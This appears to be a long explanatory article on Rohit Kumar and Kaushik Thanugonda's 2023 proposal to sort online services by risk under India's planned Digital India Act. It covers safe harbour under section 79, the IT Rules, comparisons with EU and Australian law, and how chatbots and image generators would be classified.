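# Rohit Kumar on India's proposed Digital India Act

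## India's internet law and the plan to replace it

Rohit Kumar is a founding partner of The Quantum Hub (TQH), a public policy firm in New Delhi. In June 2023, he and a colleague, Kaushik Thanugonda, wrote an article for the newspaper *The Hindu* about the proposed Digital India Act. India's government meant the act to replace the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), the country's main statute on online services. Among other things, the IT Act governs when the operator of a website or app is legally liable for what users post. Kumar and Thanugonda wanted the new law to sort services by risk and size.

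Ministers were then promising a first draft by the end of June, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which is responsible for both laws, was consulting on what the new one should contain. PWOnlyIAS's *Laying the foundation for a future-ready digital India* (2023), a digest of the article for civil service candidates, is dated 27 June, three days before that deadline.

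### Kumar and his firm

Before going into business, Kumar worked for a few years at PRS Legislative Research and was head of policy and research for Baijayant "Jay" Panda, then a member of the lower house of Parliament, according to *Rohit Kumar*, a short profile in India Development Review. He also co-founded Young Leaders for Active Citizenship, which is now TQH's training arm and helps legislators' offices and ministries with research.

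The Quantum Hub (TQH), founded in 2017, does research and advocacy, partly for companies with a stake in the laws it studies. In a May 2025 job advertisement, *Manager, Public Policy*, the firm counted "several tech majors" among its clients and listed intermediary liability and AI regulation among its subjects. An undated advertisement, online by May 2024, names Amazon, Zoom and the caller-identification app Truecaller. It also mentions policy work in India for Match Group, which owns Tinder, and collaboration with NASSCOM, the technology industry's trade association. Amazon and Match Group also appear in an advertisement from the Covid pandemic. The two lists also include a state government, UN agencies and the Gates Foundation. Both mix current and past engagements, so they do not show who was paying TQH in June 2023.

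Rules that sort online services into classes would plausibly affect all four named companies. TQH also expects its analysts to write opinion pieces as a way of "amplifying policy solutions". It lists this duty alongside client work and in-house research without tying it to either. The advertisements do not connect the *Hindu* article to any client.

### How the immunity works

The IT Act treats online services as "intermediaries". An intermediary for a particular electronic record is a person who receives, stores or transmits it on someone else's behalf, or who "provides any service with respect to that record". According to DeepStrat (2023), an Indian think tank, the definition was meant to cover telecom and internet providers, search engines, sites for payments, auctions and shopping, and even cyber cafes. Social media is not on the list but is covered by the definition's general wording.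 Since the definition depends on what someone does with a record, a company can be an intermediary for one part of its business and not for another. A shopping site is an intermediary for a customer's review, but hardly for a product description written by its own staff.

Section 79 of the Act gives intermediaries conditional immunity, usually called safe harbour. Prakash (2012) reproduces the text in *Section 79 of the Information Technology Act*. Suppose a user of a video site uploads a clip that defames a shopkeeper. Without section 79, the shopkeeper could try to hold the site liable alongside the user. Under section 79(1), the site is not liable for third-party information if it meets the conditions in sub-sections (2) and (3).

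Sub-section (2) sets two conditions. First, the site must either only provide access to a communication system, or not initiate the transmission, select its receiver, or select or modify its contents. Second, it must observe "due diligence" and follow any guidelines the central government prescribes. The second condition has let the government add duties over the years without going back to Parliament.

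Under sub-section (3), a site loses its immunity if it conspired in, aided or induced the unlawful act. It also loses immunity if it has "actual knowledge" of the unlawful material, or the government has notified it of the material, and it fails to remove the material expeditiously.

In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a private complaint does not give a site actual knowledge. If the shopkeeper's complaint were enough, the site would have to judge for itself whether the clip was defamatory, and the safe course would be to delete it. The Court also struck down a ban on "grossly offensive" online speech in the same case. *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on disinformation, explains that actual knowledge now means a court order, so a site loses immunity only if it ignores an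 order from a court or the government.

The shopkeeper therefore goes to court. Once the site receives the order, it has 36 hours to take the clip down under the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (the IT Rules). The site keeps its immunity under section 79(1) if it complies and loses it under rule 7 if it does not.

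*Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India* explains that a claimant must show not only that safe harbour does not apply, but also that the content was illegal and that the platform bears secondary liability for it. India has no regulator that fines platforms for breaking the IT Rules, and when the chapter was written, no court had finally held a platform liable for hosting unlawful user content. The threat of liability still matters to platforms because Indian law makes so many kinds of speech criminal. The government can also act more directly under section 69A of the Act, by ordering services to block content on grounds such as national security and public order. Refusing can lead to up to seven years in prison. Between 2020 and 2022, the government used that section to block more than a hundred apps, including TikTok.

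The IT Rules require a service to acknowledge a user's complaint within 24 hours and resolve it within fifteen days. The deadline for resolving it is 72 hours for requests to remove most kinds of content that the rules prohibit. Resolving a complaint does not necessarily mean deleting the post. If the person concerned complains about intimate images or impersonation, including "artificially morphed images", the service must take all reasonable steps to remove the material within 24 hours of the complaint.

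An amendment in October 2022 required services to make "reasonable efforts" to cause users not to post prohibited content. Previously, they only had to forbid it in their terms. Read literally, the change could mean that a site breaches its due diligence, and so loses its immunity, as soon as a user uploads something unlawful. *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India* rejects that reading, arguing that ministry rules cannot override an immunity that Parliament granted in the Act. That seems right as a matter of legal hierarchy, but platforms still had to work out for themselves what efforts would count as reasonable.

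### The categories in mid-2023

By the time Kumar and Thanugonda wrote, India no longer treated all intermediaries alike. The Act still put them in a single class, but MeitY had created others through the IT Rules, most recently one for online gaming in April 2023.

| Category | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary | Handles other people's electronic records | Published terms, a grievance officer, removal within 36 hours of an order |
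| Social media intermediary | Primarily or solely enables online interaction between users | The same |
| Significant social media intermediary | A social media intermediary with more than 5 million registered users in India | In addition: three officers resident in India, monthly reports, efforts to detect certain content automatically |
| Significant social media intermediary that mainly offers messaging | The same threshold | In addition: identifying the first sender of a message when a court or competent authority so orders |
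| Online gaming intermediary | Gives users access to online games | For real-money games: outside verification of the game, identity checks on players |

The government set the threshold in a separate notification, not in the rules themselves, at 50 lakh (5 million) registered users, as Bar and Bench's *Social media intermediaries with more than 50 lakh registered users in India* reported. Above that threshold, the chief compliance officer, one of the three resident officers, can be personally liable if the company fails in its due diligence. A large platform must also notify users before removing their posts on its own initiative, and give them a chance to dispute the decision. The gaming duties were not yet in operation. They were to start three months after MeitY had designated three industry bodies to verify games, unless the government chose an earlier date.

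Size therefore mattered only for social media. A marketplace or search engine with far more than 5 million users stayed in the basic class because interaction between users is not its main purpose. However, rule 6 allowed the Ministry of Electronics and IT to impose any of the heavier duties on any other intermediary whose service created a "material risk of harm", judged by whether users could interact on it and whether posts could spread widely. Indian law thus already provided for assessing risk, but only harms to the state and public order counted, such as threats to national security. Fraud against a buyer or the stalking of a dating-app user would not qualify. The rules also made some allowance for services that merely pass data along, by not counting automatic, temporary storage without editorial control as hosting.

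### What MeitY presented in March 2023

On 9 March 2023, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state at MeitY, held a consultation in Bengaluru. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Explained* treats this as the official announcement that a new act would replace the old one. The ministry's slides for the event, *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), are the fullest public statement of its plans.

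MeitY's first argument against the IT Act was its age. India had 5.5 million people online in 2000 and 850 million by 2023. Parliament had written the Act chiefly to give legal recognition to electronic records, transactions and signatures. In an annex, the ministry listed the gaps that had opened since. The Act had no comprehensive provisions on user rights, recognised few of the newer harms and did not distinguish between harmful and illegal content. It did not deal adequately with data protection, high-risk automated decisions or digital monopolies. There was also no single coordinated regulator or quick way to settle disputes. The ministry conceded that platforms had begun to act on harmful content, citing WhatsApp's ban of 9.72 million Indian accounts, but said this was not enough.

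The outline of the new law was broad. Its section on an open internet covered competition, app stores and advertising technology. The section on online safety covered revenge porn, cyberbullying, age limits on addictive services, a right to be forgotten, spy-camera glasses and the regulation of high-risk AI systems. A section on accountability covered algorithmic transparency, periodic risk assessments, penalties and a specialised body to decide disputes. MeitY wanted the statute to set out principles and leave the detail to rules that the ministry could update. That would keep the law current, but even a finished bill would leave many of companies' obligations undecided.

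MeitY devoted one slide to intermediaries. It listed e-commerce, digital media, search engines, gaming, AI, streaming, telecom providers, advertising technology and significant social media intermediaries as different types, and stated a "need for separate rules for each class of intermediaries". Below that, it asked whether there should be safe harbour at all, a question that soon drew most of the controversy. DeepStrat's *Themes for DIA* notes that the ministry presented its plan to classify intermediaries at two public consultations.

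The slide gave no test for telling the classes apart, and the labels overlap. The labels are also based on different criteria. A telecom provider is a type of business, AI is a technology that a search engine or a game may contain, and a significant social media intermediary is defined partly by its number of users. A messaging service inside a shopping app could fall under several classes or none. Kumar and Thanugonda's article was in effect a response to this part of the plan.

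### The draft that did not arrive

By then, the promise of a draft was a year old. Tejasi Panjiar and Prateek Waghre of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, traced the early delays in the magazine Frontline in March 2023. There was talk of a release as early as May 2022, but no draft appeared. The ministry then gave December 2022 as the date, but released nothing that month either. When the consultation opened in Bengaluru, MeitY had published neither a draft bill nor a white paper, so Panjiar and Waghre had to infer its intentions from slides and officials' remarks.

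In Lokmat Times' *Minister holds consultations on proposed Digital India Bill* (2023), a report from the news agency IANS, government officials said that for the first time stakeholders were discussing the "design, architecture and goals" of a bill before its introduction. They credited this to the prime minister's consultative approach to lawmaking.

Early discussion of a bill's aims has some merit, because people who see a bill only when it is finished can rarely change its structure. But definitions matter most in a law that sorts companies into classes, and nobody can test them before they are written, so a slide presentation gives the public little to comment on. MeitY's own plan in the March slides was to study foreign laws, then draft the bill, then hold consultations. Panjiar and Waghre asked the ministry to follow the government's 2014 consultation policy, which provides for a comment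 period of at least 30 days and publication of the comments.

No draft had appeared by the end of June 2023 either. In December 2023, Chandrasekhar said the law was unlikely to come before the general election due the following spring. In January 2025, after the election, the *Financial Express* reported that MeitY's secretary, its most senior civil servant, had said the ministry would not rush the legislation.

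MeitY appears to have published no draft since. It has continued to amend the IT Rules instead. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026), dated 16 April, asks the ministry to withdraw a new set of proposed amendments. More than three years after the Bengaluru presentation, the government was still regulating platforms by setting conditions on their immunity under the Act it had promised to replace.

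Kumar has made no known public remark on the delay or on how the consultation was conducted, and the 2023 article reports the government's timetable without criticising it.

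## Kumar's proposal to sort online services by risk

Kumar and Thanugonda agreed with MeitY that the law should distinguish between online services, but they wanted a few categories and a risk assessment instead of separate rules for each type of service. Insights on India's *Editorial Analysis* (2023), a digest for civil service candidates, summarises the argument and proposal in their article, "Laying the foundation for a future-ready digital India", point by point.

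### The argument

Kumar and Thanugonda start from the principle that the law should keep obligations to a minimum, match them to a company's ability and size, and place fewer on services that pose less risk.

In their view, the existing law ignores this and treats internet providers, websites, shopping platforms and cloud services much alike. Their examples are Microsoft Teams, the workplace chat and meetings tool, and the customer management software of the Indian company Zoho. Both have a closed set of users, because a business buys licences for its staff. A false rumour posted there reaches colleagues and is unlikely to go viral. They argue that regulating such tools like ordinary social media makes business more expensive and increases the companies' liability, with no real gain in safety.

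It is less clear whether Indian law did regulate them that way. Kumar and Thanugonda thought the category of social media intermediary could include video calls, matrimonial sites, email and even comment sections, but the ministry had read it more narrowly. According to MeitY's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021), a guide to the IT Rules without legal force, email, search, online storage, internet access and business transactions typically fall outside the category because enabling interaction is not their main purpose. The guide also lists three signs of a social media service: tools such as "follow" that build an audience, contact with strangers, and features that help content go viral. Most offices use Teams in ways that involve little of any of these.

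The label also added no duties until a service passed 5 million registered users. The stronger complaint is that all intermediaries shared certain duties, so a cloud storage company and a social network faced the same deadlines for taking content down.

Kumar and Thanugonda cite a 72-hour limit for both answering law enforcement requests and resolving requests to take content down. The figure is right for law enforcement requests. In the version of the rules in force from April 2023, the Ministry of Electronics and IT gave most services 72 hours to hand over information to an authorised agency. The figure is only partly right for takedowns. Most user complaints had a 72-hour limit, which dates from the October 2022 amendment according to PRS Legislative Research's *Amendments to IT Rules 2021*, but the limit was 36 hours for takedown orders and 24 hours for complaints about intimate images.

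If anything, the error understates their case, and the deadlines have become much shorter since. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update* (2026), a law firm's note, lists the limits that took effect on 20 February 2026: three hours for takedown orders, two hours for intimate images, 36 hours for urgent complaints and seven days for the rest. The firm warns that these "may be practically impossible to meet". The limits are part of rule 3, which covers all intermediaries. A small software company usually cannot staff a removal desk overnight as a global social network can, so the complaint about uniform duties is stronger now than it was in 2023.

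Kumar and Thanugonda direct the last premise at MeitY's plan. They accept that detailed, product-by-product classes could make services safer and more accountable, but doubt that such classes would be future-proof. The ministry had set this standard itself, listing "Being Future-proof and Future-ready" among the law's objectives in its slides, *Proposed Digital India Act*. A list of products does go out of date, but this matters less if the list is in rules that a ministry can amend in weeks, as MeitY intended. Companies would then have a current list, but it could change at any time.

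Kumar and Thanugonda conclude from these premises that the law should define a few categories, have services assess their risks, and use the results to assign each service to a category.

### The scheme

| Services | Duties |
|---|---|
| Micro and small enterprises; conduit and caching services | No major obligations |
| Services that are not communication services, such as search engines and marketplaces | Appoint a grievance officer, cooperate with law enforcement, identify advertising, take down problematic content within a reasonable time |
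| Communication services, on which end users interact with each other | Assess risk by number of active users, risk of harm and potential for harmful content to go viral |
| The largest communication services, such as Twitter | Special duties, such as officers based in India and an in-house appeals body with independent outside members |

Kumar would apply the exemptions first, then check whether a service's users interact with each other, and only then assess its risk. Most services would therefore be classified by function or company size before anyone had assessed their risk.

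The lighter duties are not much lighter than those search engines and marketplaces already had in 2023, when they needed a grievance officer and had to respond to law enforcement and take content down. "Reasonable" time limits might have been better than fixed ones, depending on who decided what was reasonable. The scheme would add a duty on advertising, because the IT Rules required only significant social media intermediaries to label paid content.

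The requirement that the largest platforms have officers resident in India also already existed, but the proposed appeals body was new. Since the October 2022 amendment, a user unhappy with a platform's decision could appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee, whose three members are appointed by the central government and whose orders bind the platform. Kumar and Thanugonda would have the largest platforms set up their own appeals process and include outsiders to increase confidence in it. They don't say who would choose the outsiders or whether the government's committees would continue. If the in-house body replaced the committees, the government would lose a direct say over individual posts.

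They also suggest considering "circuit breakers" to slow the spread of content. The name comes from stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move too fast. On a social network, a breaker might trip when a post is shared more than a set number of times an hour. The platform would then stop recommending the post, or limit forwarding, until a person had reviewed it. This is less drastic than deletion, and nobody has to decide at once whether the post is illegal. But it would also slow true and urgent news, which spreads quickly too. Officials have kept looking for ways to deal with amplification. In November 2026, Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reported a proposal that could make platforms liable for algorithm-driven content.

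### Seven services

**An internet provider** carries other people's data, so it is exempt as a conduit. The only uncertainty is which minor obligations it would still have. Governments rely on internet providers to block websites, and presumably no Indian government would give that up.

**A small discussion forum** is a communication service, but it would be exempt as a micro or small enterprise. Indian law defines those enterprises by investment and turnover, not by audience, so a forum with a million readers and hardly any income would also be exempt. The scheme does not address a forum run by a volunteer, which may not be an enterprise. A small forum owned by a large company would not be exempt.

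Search engines would get the lighter duties, as Kumar and Thanugonda name them as an example of services that are not communication services. Size doesn't matter at that level, so Google Search would have the same duties as a competitor a thousandth its size, unless the competitor was small enough for the small-firm exemption.

**A marketplace with user reviews** is harder to classify. The article groups online marketplaces with search engines, which covers the shop itself. But customers also answer each other's questions and dispute each other's reviews, which is interaction between end users. The IT Rules avoid this problem by classifying a service by what it "primarily or solely" does. Kumar and Thanugonda's category would need a similar qualifier, or a way to classify the reviews separately from the shop.

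Microsoft Teams is the service Kumar most clearly wants to relieve of regulatory burdens, but it meets the proposal's definition of a communication service, so it would have to assess its risks. It should score low on virality but may have many active users, and the article gives no weights for combining the three factors. Teams could have the same special duties as Twitter if "largest" means having the most users. It would probably avoid them if "largest" means having the highest overall risk, which is the only reading that fits the rest of the argument.

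WhatsApp very probably belongs at the top because it is a communication service with a huge number of users in India, who can forward messages from group to group. It also has Channels, a feature for broadcasting to a wide audience. The scheme's list of special duties is only illustrative, and it is unclear whether those duties would cover private chats as well as Channels, or what would happen to the existing duty to identify the first sender of a message.

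**X** is straightforward. Under its old name, Twitter, it is the article's own example of the largest communication services.

### The European and Australian models

Kumar and Thanugonda looked abroad for precedents and thought the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) was probably among the most developed frameworks available. They described it as having some exemptions and three tiers: hosting services, online platforms and very large online platforms.

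That leaves out the EU's broadest classes and its class for very large search engines. DeepStrat's *Classification of Intermediaries under the proposed Digital India Act* explains that the EU first divides intermediaries into conduit, caching and hosting services. Online platforms are a subset of hosting services, and very large online platforms are a subset of online platforms. According to a European Parliament summary, very large platforms and search engines must both offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling the user.

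The EU also chooses its top tier differently, by counting users. Lacourt (2026), in *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*, gives the threshold as an average of 45 million active users a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Services that pass the threshold must then assess their risks, whereas in Kumar and Thanugonda's scheme a risk assessment comes first and helps decide the tier. Their scheme can pick out a dangerous medium-sized service that the EU's top tier misses, but the EU's test is much harder for a company to dispute.

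In Australia, they write, online services are sorted into eight classes, including social media and search engines, and industry drafts a separate code for each. Services assess their risk by their potential to expose users to harmful content, such as child sexual abuse material or terrorism. DeepStrat calls the system co-regulation because companies write the codes in consultation with the online safety regulator and legislation makes them binding. The regulator can also reject a draft. In 2023 it rejected two of the eight, including the one that covered messaging, and it later wrote binding standards to replace them.

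Australia is an odd precedent for this proposal in one respect. Its eight classes are based on types of service, which is close to the product-by-product approach that Kumar and Thanugonda think will become outdated. They adopt Australia's risk assessment but not its classes.

### An Indian alternative

DeepStrat published its own proposal in December 2023, six months after the *Hindu* article. It recommends using three classifications together. The first is technical function, meaning where in the network a company operates. Firms such as Cloudflare, which deliver and protect other companies' websites, do not control what those sites post. DeepStrat complains that authorities in India and elsewhere have sent removal notices to companies at every layer of the network, regardless of their role.

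Kumar would next sort services by type, such as gaming, messaging or advertising, and adjust for how people use them and how many do. New technologies would have their own category until regulators understood them better. A draft annex lists ten types of intermediary and their typical harms, such as counterfeit goods on marketplaces, biased rankings in search, and addiction and financial loss in games.

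Both proposals are lenient towards companies that merely carry data, and DeepStrat also contrasts a meetings platform with a messaging app to show that communication tools can carry very different risks. They differ on what counts as a risk. Kumar and Thanugonda are mostly concerned with harmful content passing from user to user. DeepStrat's annex also covers harms that a company causes through its prices, rankings or design, which a test based on virality will miss. The tradeoff is a long list of types, with all the overlaps that made MeitY's slide hard to apply. DeepStrat acknowledges that large platforms now combine social networking with games, advertising and payments, but argues that broad classes are good enough because several regulators will supervise such companies anyway.

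DeepStrat is also more specific about size than Kumar and Thanugonda, who propose no number or formula and say only that someone should define thresholds and review them periodically. DeepStrat expects India's threshold of 5 million users, about 0.6 percent of the country's internet users in 2023, to go out of date quickly. It recommends a formula based on population, as in the EU. The EU's proportion, a tenth of the population, would be roughly 140 million users in India, which only a few services could reach.

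### Objections

Small services can do serious harm. A site with three employees can specialise in stolen intimate images, and its low turnover does not reduce the harm to its victims. Britain took this view in its Online Safety Bill, which was before Parliament in 2023. According to DeepStrat, the bill required every regulated search service and every regulated service on which users share content to assess the risk of illegal material. Companies then had to take only those measures that were proportionate and technically feasible.

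Kumar and Thanugonda could reply that they exempt small firms only from "major" obligations. Three resident officers and a monthly report would be a heavy burden on a small company, while deleting an image when the person in it complains would not. This is a good answer if the law expressly limits the exemption in this way and keeps the removal duties for everyone. The law should also end the exemption for small firms with very large audiences, as the EU does for any platform it designates as very large. Without those limits, the exemption would protect some of the worst sites.

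The EU puts the biggest search engines and marketplaces in its strictest tier. The European Commission designated the marketplace AliExpress in April 2023, two months before the *Hindu* article, and now lists it with 104.3 million monthly users. Under Kumar and Thanugonda's scheme, an equally large marketplace in India would have only the lighter duties.

In their defence, the special duties they list suit social networks. A circuit breaker would be of little use on a page selling phone chargers, and consumer law already deals with fake goods. This reasoning works fairly well for marketplaces but less well for search, where a single company's ranking can lead millions of people to a fraudulent site without any user forwarding anything. If duties should match risk and capacity, as Kumar and Thanugonda say, a very large search engine ought at least to assess its risks, and it certainly has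 the resources to do so. Their scheme could require this without any other change, and it would be more consistent if it did.

A service that assesses its own risk has a reason to score itself low, because a high score brings more duties. The EU has less of this problem because a company cannot leave the top tier by reporting that its risks are low. The EU also requires audits, and DeepStrat puts the maximum fine for breaking the EU's act at 6 percent of annual turnover.

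The problem is less serious for two of the three factors. An outsider with access to the data can check a count of active users. Potential for virality depends largely on visible features such as public posts, follower counts and forwarding, and MeitY's 2021 guide already used signs of this kind. Companies have the most room to understate the third factor, risk of harm. Kumar and Thanugonda want the metrics and thresholds defined and periodically reviewed "in consultation with industry", and they name no other group. Consulting companies makes sense because they know their own systems best, but the people who bear the risk and the researchers who study it have at least as good a claim to be heard. The scheme as published also has no auditor. This is the most damaging of the four objections because the whole top half of the scheme depends on honest assessments.

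Finally, "communication service" is a fixed category of the sort Kumar and Thanugonda warn against, and services may not stay within such categories. In September 2023 The Dialogue (2023), a policy organisation, told India's telecom regulator that the functions of internet communication services overlap so much that rigid classification is futile. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026), for example, describes WhatsApp as a "hybrid service", part private messaging and part online platform. Only its Channels feature counted towards the threshold for designation, with an average of 51.7 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS.

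One broad category should still last longer than ten narrow ones, because regulators can ask whether users interact with each other on almost any new service. But the answer is increasingly yes, now that shops, games and payment apps have chat functions. Classing each feature separately, as the Commission did with Channels, would keep the category from covering everything, but it would mean more work for regulators and companies. It would not help with chatbots, because their users talk to software and not to other users.

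## What the proposal means for safe harbour and AI

### The dispute over abolishing safe harbour

When MeitY asked in March 2023 whether there should be safe harbour at all, it was thinking mainly of social media. The government believed platforms were using the immunity as a "free pass" to leave objectionable posts up, according to *Safe harbour exemptions available to intermediaries*, a Bar and Bench column by the lawyer Ankit Tripathi. Tripathi opposes abolishing safe harbour but accepts that it has often led to poor moderation and fact-checking. He also mentions reports of a halfway option, in which the central government would decide case by case which services got immunity. That might worry a platform almost as much as abolition, since it would have to stay on good terms with the ministry to keep its immunity.

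Later in March 2023, the Broadband India Forum, an industry body, held a discussion of the plan. Sur (2023), in *Stakeholders Air Reservation Over Government's Plan to Remove Safe Harbour Provisions*, reported that the participants could accept conditions on safe harbour but not its removal. Sunil Abraham, a public policy director at Meta, called it "core to the possibilities of the internet" and said the global debate was about which due diligence duties to attach to it. He wanted the new act to rely on self-regulation and co-regulation instead of "executive discretion". Meta has a stake in this, but no large host can check millions of posts a day for defamation before they appear.

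Other speakers were more worried about the state than about platforms. Amrita Choudhury, director of the internet policy group CCAOI, asked for light rules on emerging technology and a way to hold the government to account. Saikat Datta, chief executive of DeepStrat, wanted the act to define narrowly when agencies may carry out surveillance.

Tripathi notes that police have opened criminal cases against shopping sites because outside sellers listed counterfeit goods there, even with section 79 in force. Tripathi argues that if a site had to claim immunity in each case, it might need a full trial to get it. Small services would have to pay for AI tools to monitor their users, and services of every size would have a reason to delete lawful posts. Tripathi also thinks it irrational to treat marketplaces like social networks here, which is close to Kumar and Thanugonda's complaint about uniform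 duties.

The government has kept safe harbour but has begun to dispute where it applies. Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (September 2026) reported that the government was questioning whether Meta is an intermediary for the advertisements it carries. The government has a reasonable case, because Meta sells the space and its systems choose who sees each advertisement, while section 79 generally protects a service only if it does not select the receiver.

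### What fewer duties would do to immunity

In their 2023 article, Kumar and Thanugonda do not argue for or against abolishing safe harbour. Kumar has no known signed article or quoted remark on safe harbour, MeitY's 2024 advisories on AI, the rules on synthetic content or an AI law. The scheme's effect on immunity can therefore only be inferred.

If section 79 survived in its present form, a service with fewer duties would have fewer ways to lose its immunity. Suppose a court orders a small discussion forum to remove a post, and the order arrives at one in the morning. The current rules give the forum three hours, so if its owner wakes at seven and deletes the post then, the forum has already failed in its due diligence. Under Kumar and Thanugonda's scheme, the forum would have no major obligations, and even a mid-sized search engine would have a "reasonable" time to comply. Section 79 itself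 would still require the forum to remove unlawful material "expeditiously", even if it were exempt from the rules.

By the same reasoning, immunity would be easier to lose for the largest platforms, because each of their special duties, such as appointing resident officers, would be another condition of safe harbour. A platform that appointed an officer a month late could then face liability for what its users wrote, even though the delay had little to do with that content. In the EU, a platform that breaks its due diligence duties can be fined, but it does not lose its immunity for users' content on that ground alone. Fines would suit graded duties better than loss of immunity, because a regulator can adjust a fine to the breach and to the company. Kumar and Thanugonda do not discuss the choice between the two.

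Abolishing safe harbour would undo much of the scheme's benefit for small firms. An exempt forum would not have to appoint officers or write reports, but a person defamed by one of its users could still try to hold it liable. A large platform could afford lawyers to defend such a claim, but the forum would probably close its comments.

### Chatbots and image generators

Chatbots are a good test of Kumar and Thanugonda's claim that a few risk-based categories would outlast a list of products. The article does not mention AI, although ChatGPT had come out seven months earlier.

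A chatbot would seem to belong with search engines and marketplaces in the group with lighter duties, rather than with communication services, because its users talk to a machine instead of each other. Its operator would then not have to assess its risks, even if it had a hundred million users.

The duty to take down problematic content also fits chatbots badly. If a chatbot wrongly tells one user that a shopkeeper has a conviction for fraud, there may be no public post to delete. The shopkeeper needs the chatbot to stop repeating the claim to other people, which means changing the system or filtering its answers. A chatbot can also give the same dangerous medical advice in thousands of private conversations without any user forwarding it.

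The operator of a social network with a built-in image generator would have to assess the network's risks, because the network is a communication service. Those risks would clearly include users making and posting fake nudes. But if the same company offered the same generator on a separate website where users couldn't contact each other, the generator would fall into the more lightly regulated group. Someone could still make a fake nude on the website and post it on the network a minute later. Adding a group chat to the website might move the generator back into the stricter group.

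Assessing every service for risk, whether or not its users interact, could fix the scheme, but this would take more than deleting the word "communication". A chatbot would score near zero on virality, so averaging that score with those for user numbers and harm could hide a serious danger. A high harm score would therefore have to be enough by itself, and "harm" would have to include what the system produces as well as what users send each other. The exemption for small firms would also need an exception, since a handful of people can build an app for making fake nudes on top of someone else's model.

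These changes would create more paperwork for the companies whose burden Kumar and Thanugonda wanted to reduce. A maker of customer management software would have to assess its risks like everyone else. A short screening form could limit the extra work, with a full assessment only for services that showed some sign of danger. The revised scheme could handle chatbots reasonably well, but it would depend even more on companies' honesty about their own risks.

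Australia has dealt with chatbots by adding to its list of service types. One of its eight types is a broad remainder that covers most websites and apps, including standalone chatbots. The regulator's binding standards, in force since December 2024, include a category for high-impact generative AI within that remainder. Industry codes registered in September 2025 also cover companion chatbots, with duties to keep sexual and self-harm material from children. This weakens the argument that types of service go out of date. Australia's list lasted because it included a catch-all type that the regulator could subdivide.

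The EU's Digital Services Act has no class for chatbots, so regulators have had to fit them into the existing ones. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025, far above the threshold for a very large search engine. Grok is built into X, so the European Commission could start from the duties X already had. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions. Kumar and Thanugonda's scheme would similarly make chatbots built into a platform easier to regulate than standalone ones. The EU at least has a strict tier for search engines that can cover a chatbot.

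DeepStrat's separate category for new technologies would avoid forcing chatbots into the wrong class, but someone would still have to decide what duties apply in the meantime.

### Whether generative AI can be an intermediary

Section 79 protects intermediaries from liability for other people's information, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot's answer counts as that. Classifying a chatbot therefore does not settle whether its operator has safe harbour.

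According to the legal guide Chambers, AI-generated content is unlikely to meet section 79's condition that the service exercise no editorial control. Writing the whole text involves more control over it than editing does.

*Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, by Rajkotwala and Ghopesh, has the most detailed analysis. It starts with the definition of an intermediary. Generative AI creates material, so it fits poorly under the part of the definition about receiving, storing or transmitting other people's records. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh think some AI services can qualify under the other part, which covers "any service with respect to that record".

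Indian courts have read those words broadly enough to cover quite active intermediaries. In *Snapdeal v. GoDaddy*, the Delhi High Court accepted that a domain name registrar could offer brokerage and still be an intermediary, and in *Amazon v. Amway* it accepted the same of a marketplace that provided warehousing and packaging. But Rajkotwala and Ghopesh point out that in both cases the service related to a record somebody else had already created. They take the word "that" to require such a record.

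On this reading, whether an AI tool counts as an intermediary depends on how the company deploys it. When a user of X tags Grok under a post and asks about it, X is already hosting that post for someone else, and Grok's reply leaves it unchanged. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, similarly answers questions about a product that is already listed. Both could count as services with respect to a record. With a standalone chatbot, the only possible record is the user's prompt. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh argue that a prompt exists to trigger the answer and does not circulate as a record. If prompts were enough, almost any software that processes what a user types could claim to be an intermediary.

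The companies' best argument is that the user is the real author. Under the IT Act, the operator of a system that produces messages automatically may count as their originator. But a chatbot acts on a person's instructions, and if that makes the user the originator, the output is third-party information and section 79 can apply. This argument works tolerably well when a user asks for a defamatory poem about a neighbour, but badly for the invented fraud conviction, where the user asked an innocent question and the falsehood came from the system. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh also see such made-up claims as a weak point, even for a system like Grok that is replying to an existing post.

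They expect the question of whether AI companies qualify for safe harbour to arise mainly in private lawsuits. The government does not want to argue that AI companies fall outside its own rules, and the companies do not want to lose safe harbour. But someone suing an AI company for defamation would have good reason to argue that safe harbour does not apply.

A chatbot company that is not an intermediary has no safe harbour to lose, so regulators cannot use the threat of losing it to make the company comply. If a new act placed chatbots in any of Kumar and Thanugonda's categories, it would need to impose duties that do not depend on safe harbour and set penalties for breaching them.

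### The rules India adopted instead

MeitY instead regulated AI through the conditions for immunity. On 10 February 2026 it amended the IT Rules to cover "synthetically generated information", the rules' term for deepfakes and other AI-made or AI-altered content. According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, the new duties include labels and provenance requirements (information that helps trace where a file came from).

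According to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), intermediaries that offer tools for making synthetic content must use technical measures to prevent prohibited material and must label the rest prominently. Social media services with more than 5 million users must also ask users to declare whether their content is AI-generated, and use technical tools to check the answers.

| Service | Kumar and Thanugonda's scheme | IT Rules since February 2026 |
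|---|---|---|
| Text-only chatbot | Lighter duties | No labelling duty, because the rules on synthetic content cover only audio and visual material |
| Standalone image generator | Lighter duties | Must block prohibited images and label others, if it is an intermediary |
| Image generator inside a large social network | Risk assessment, possibly special duties | The same, and the network must also check users' declarations |

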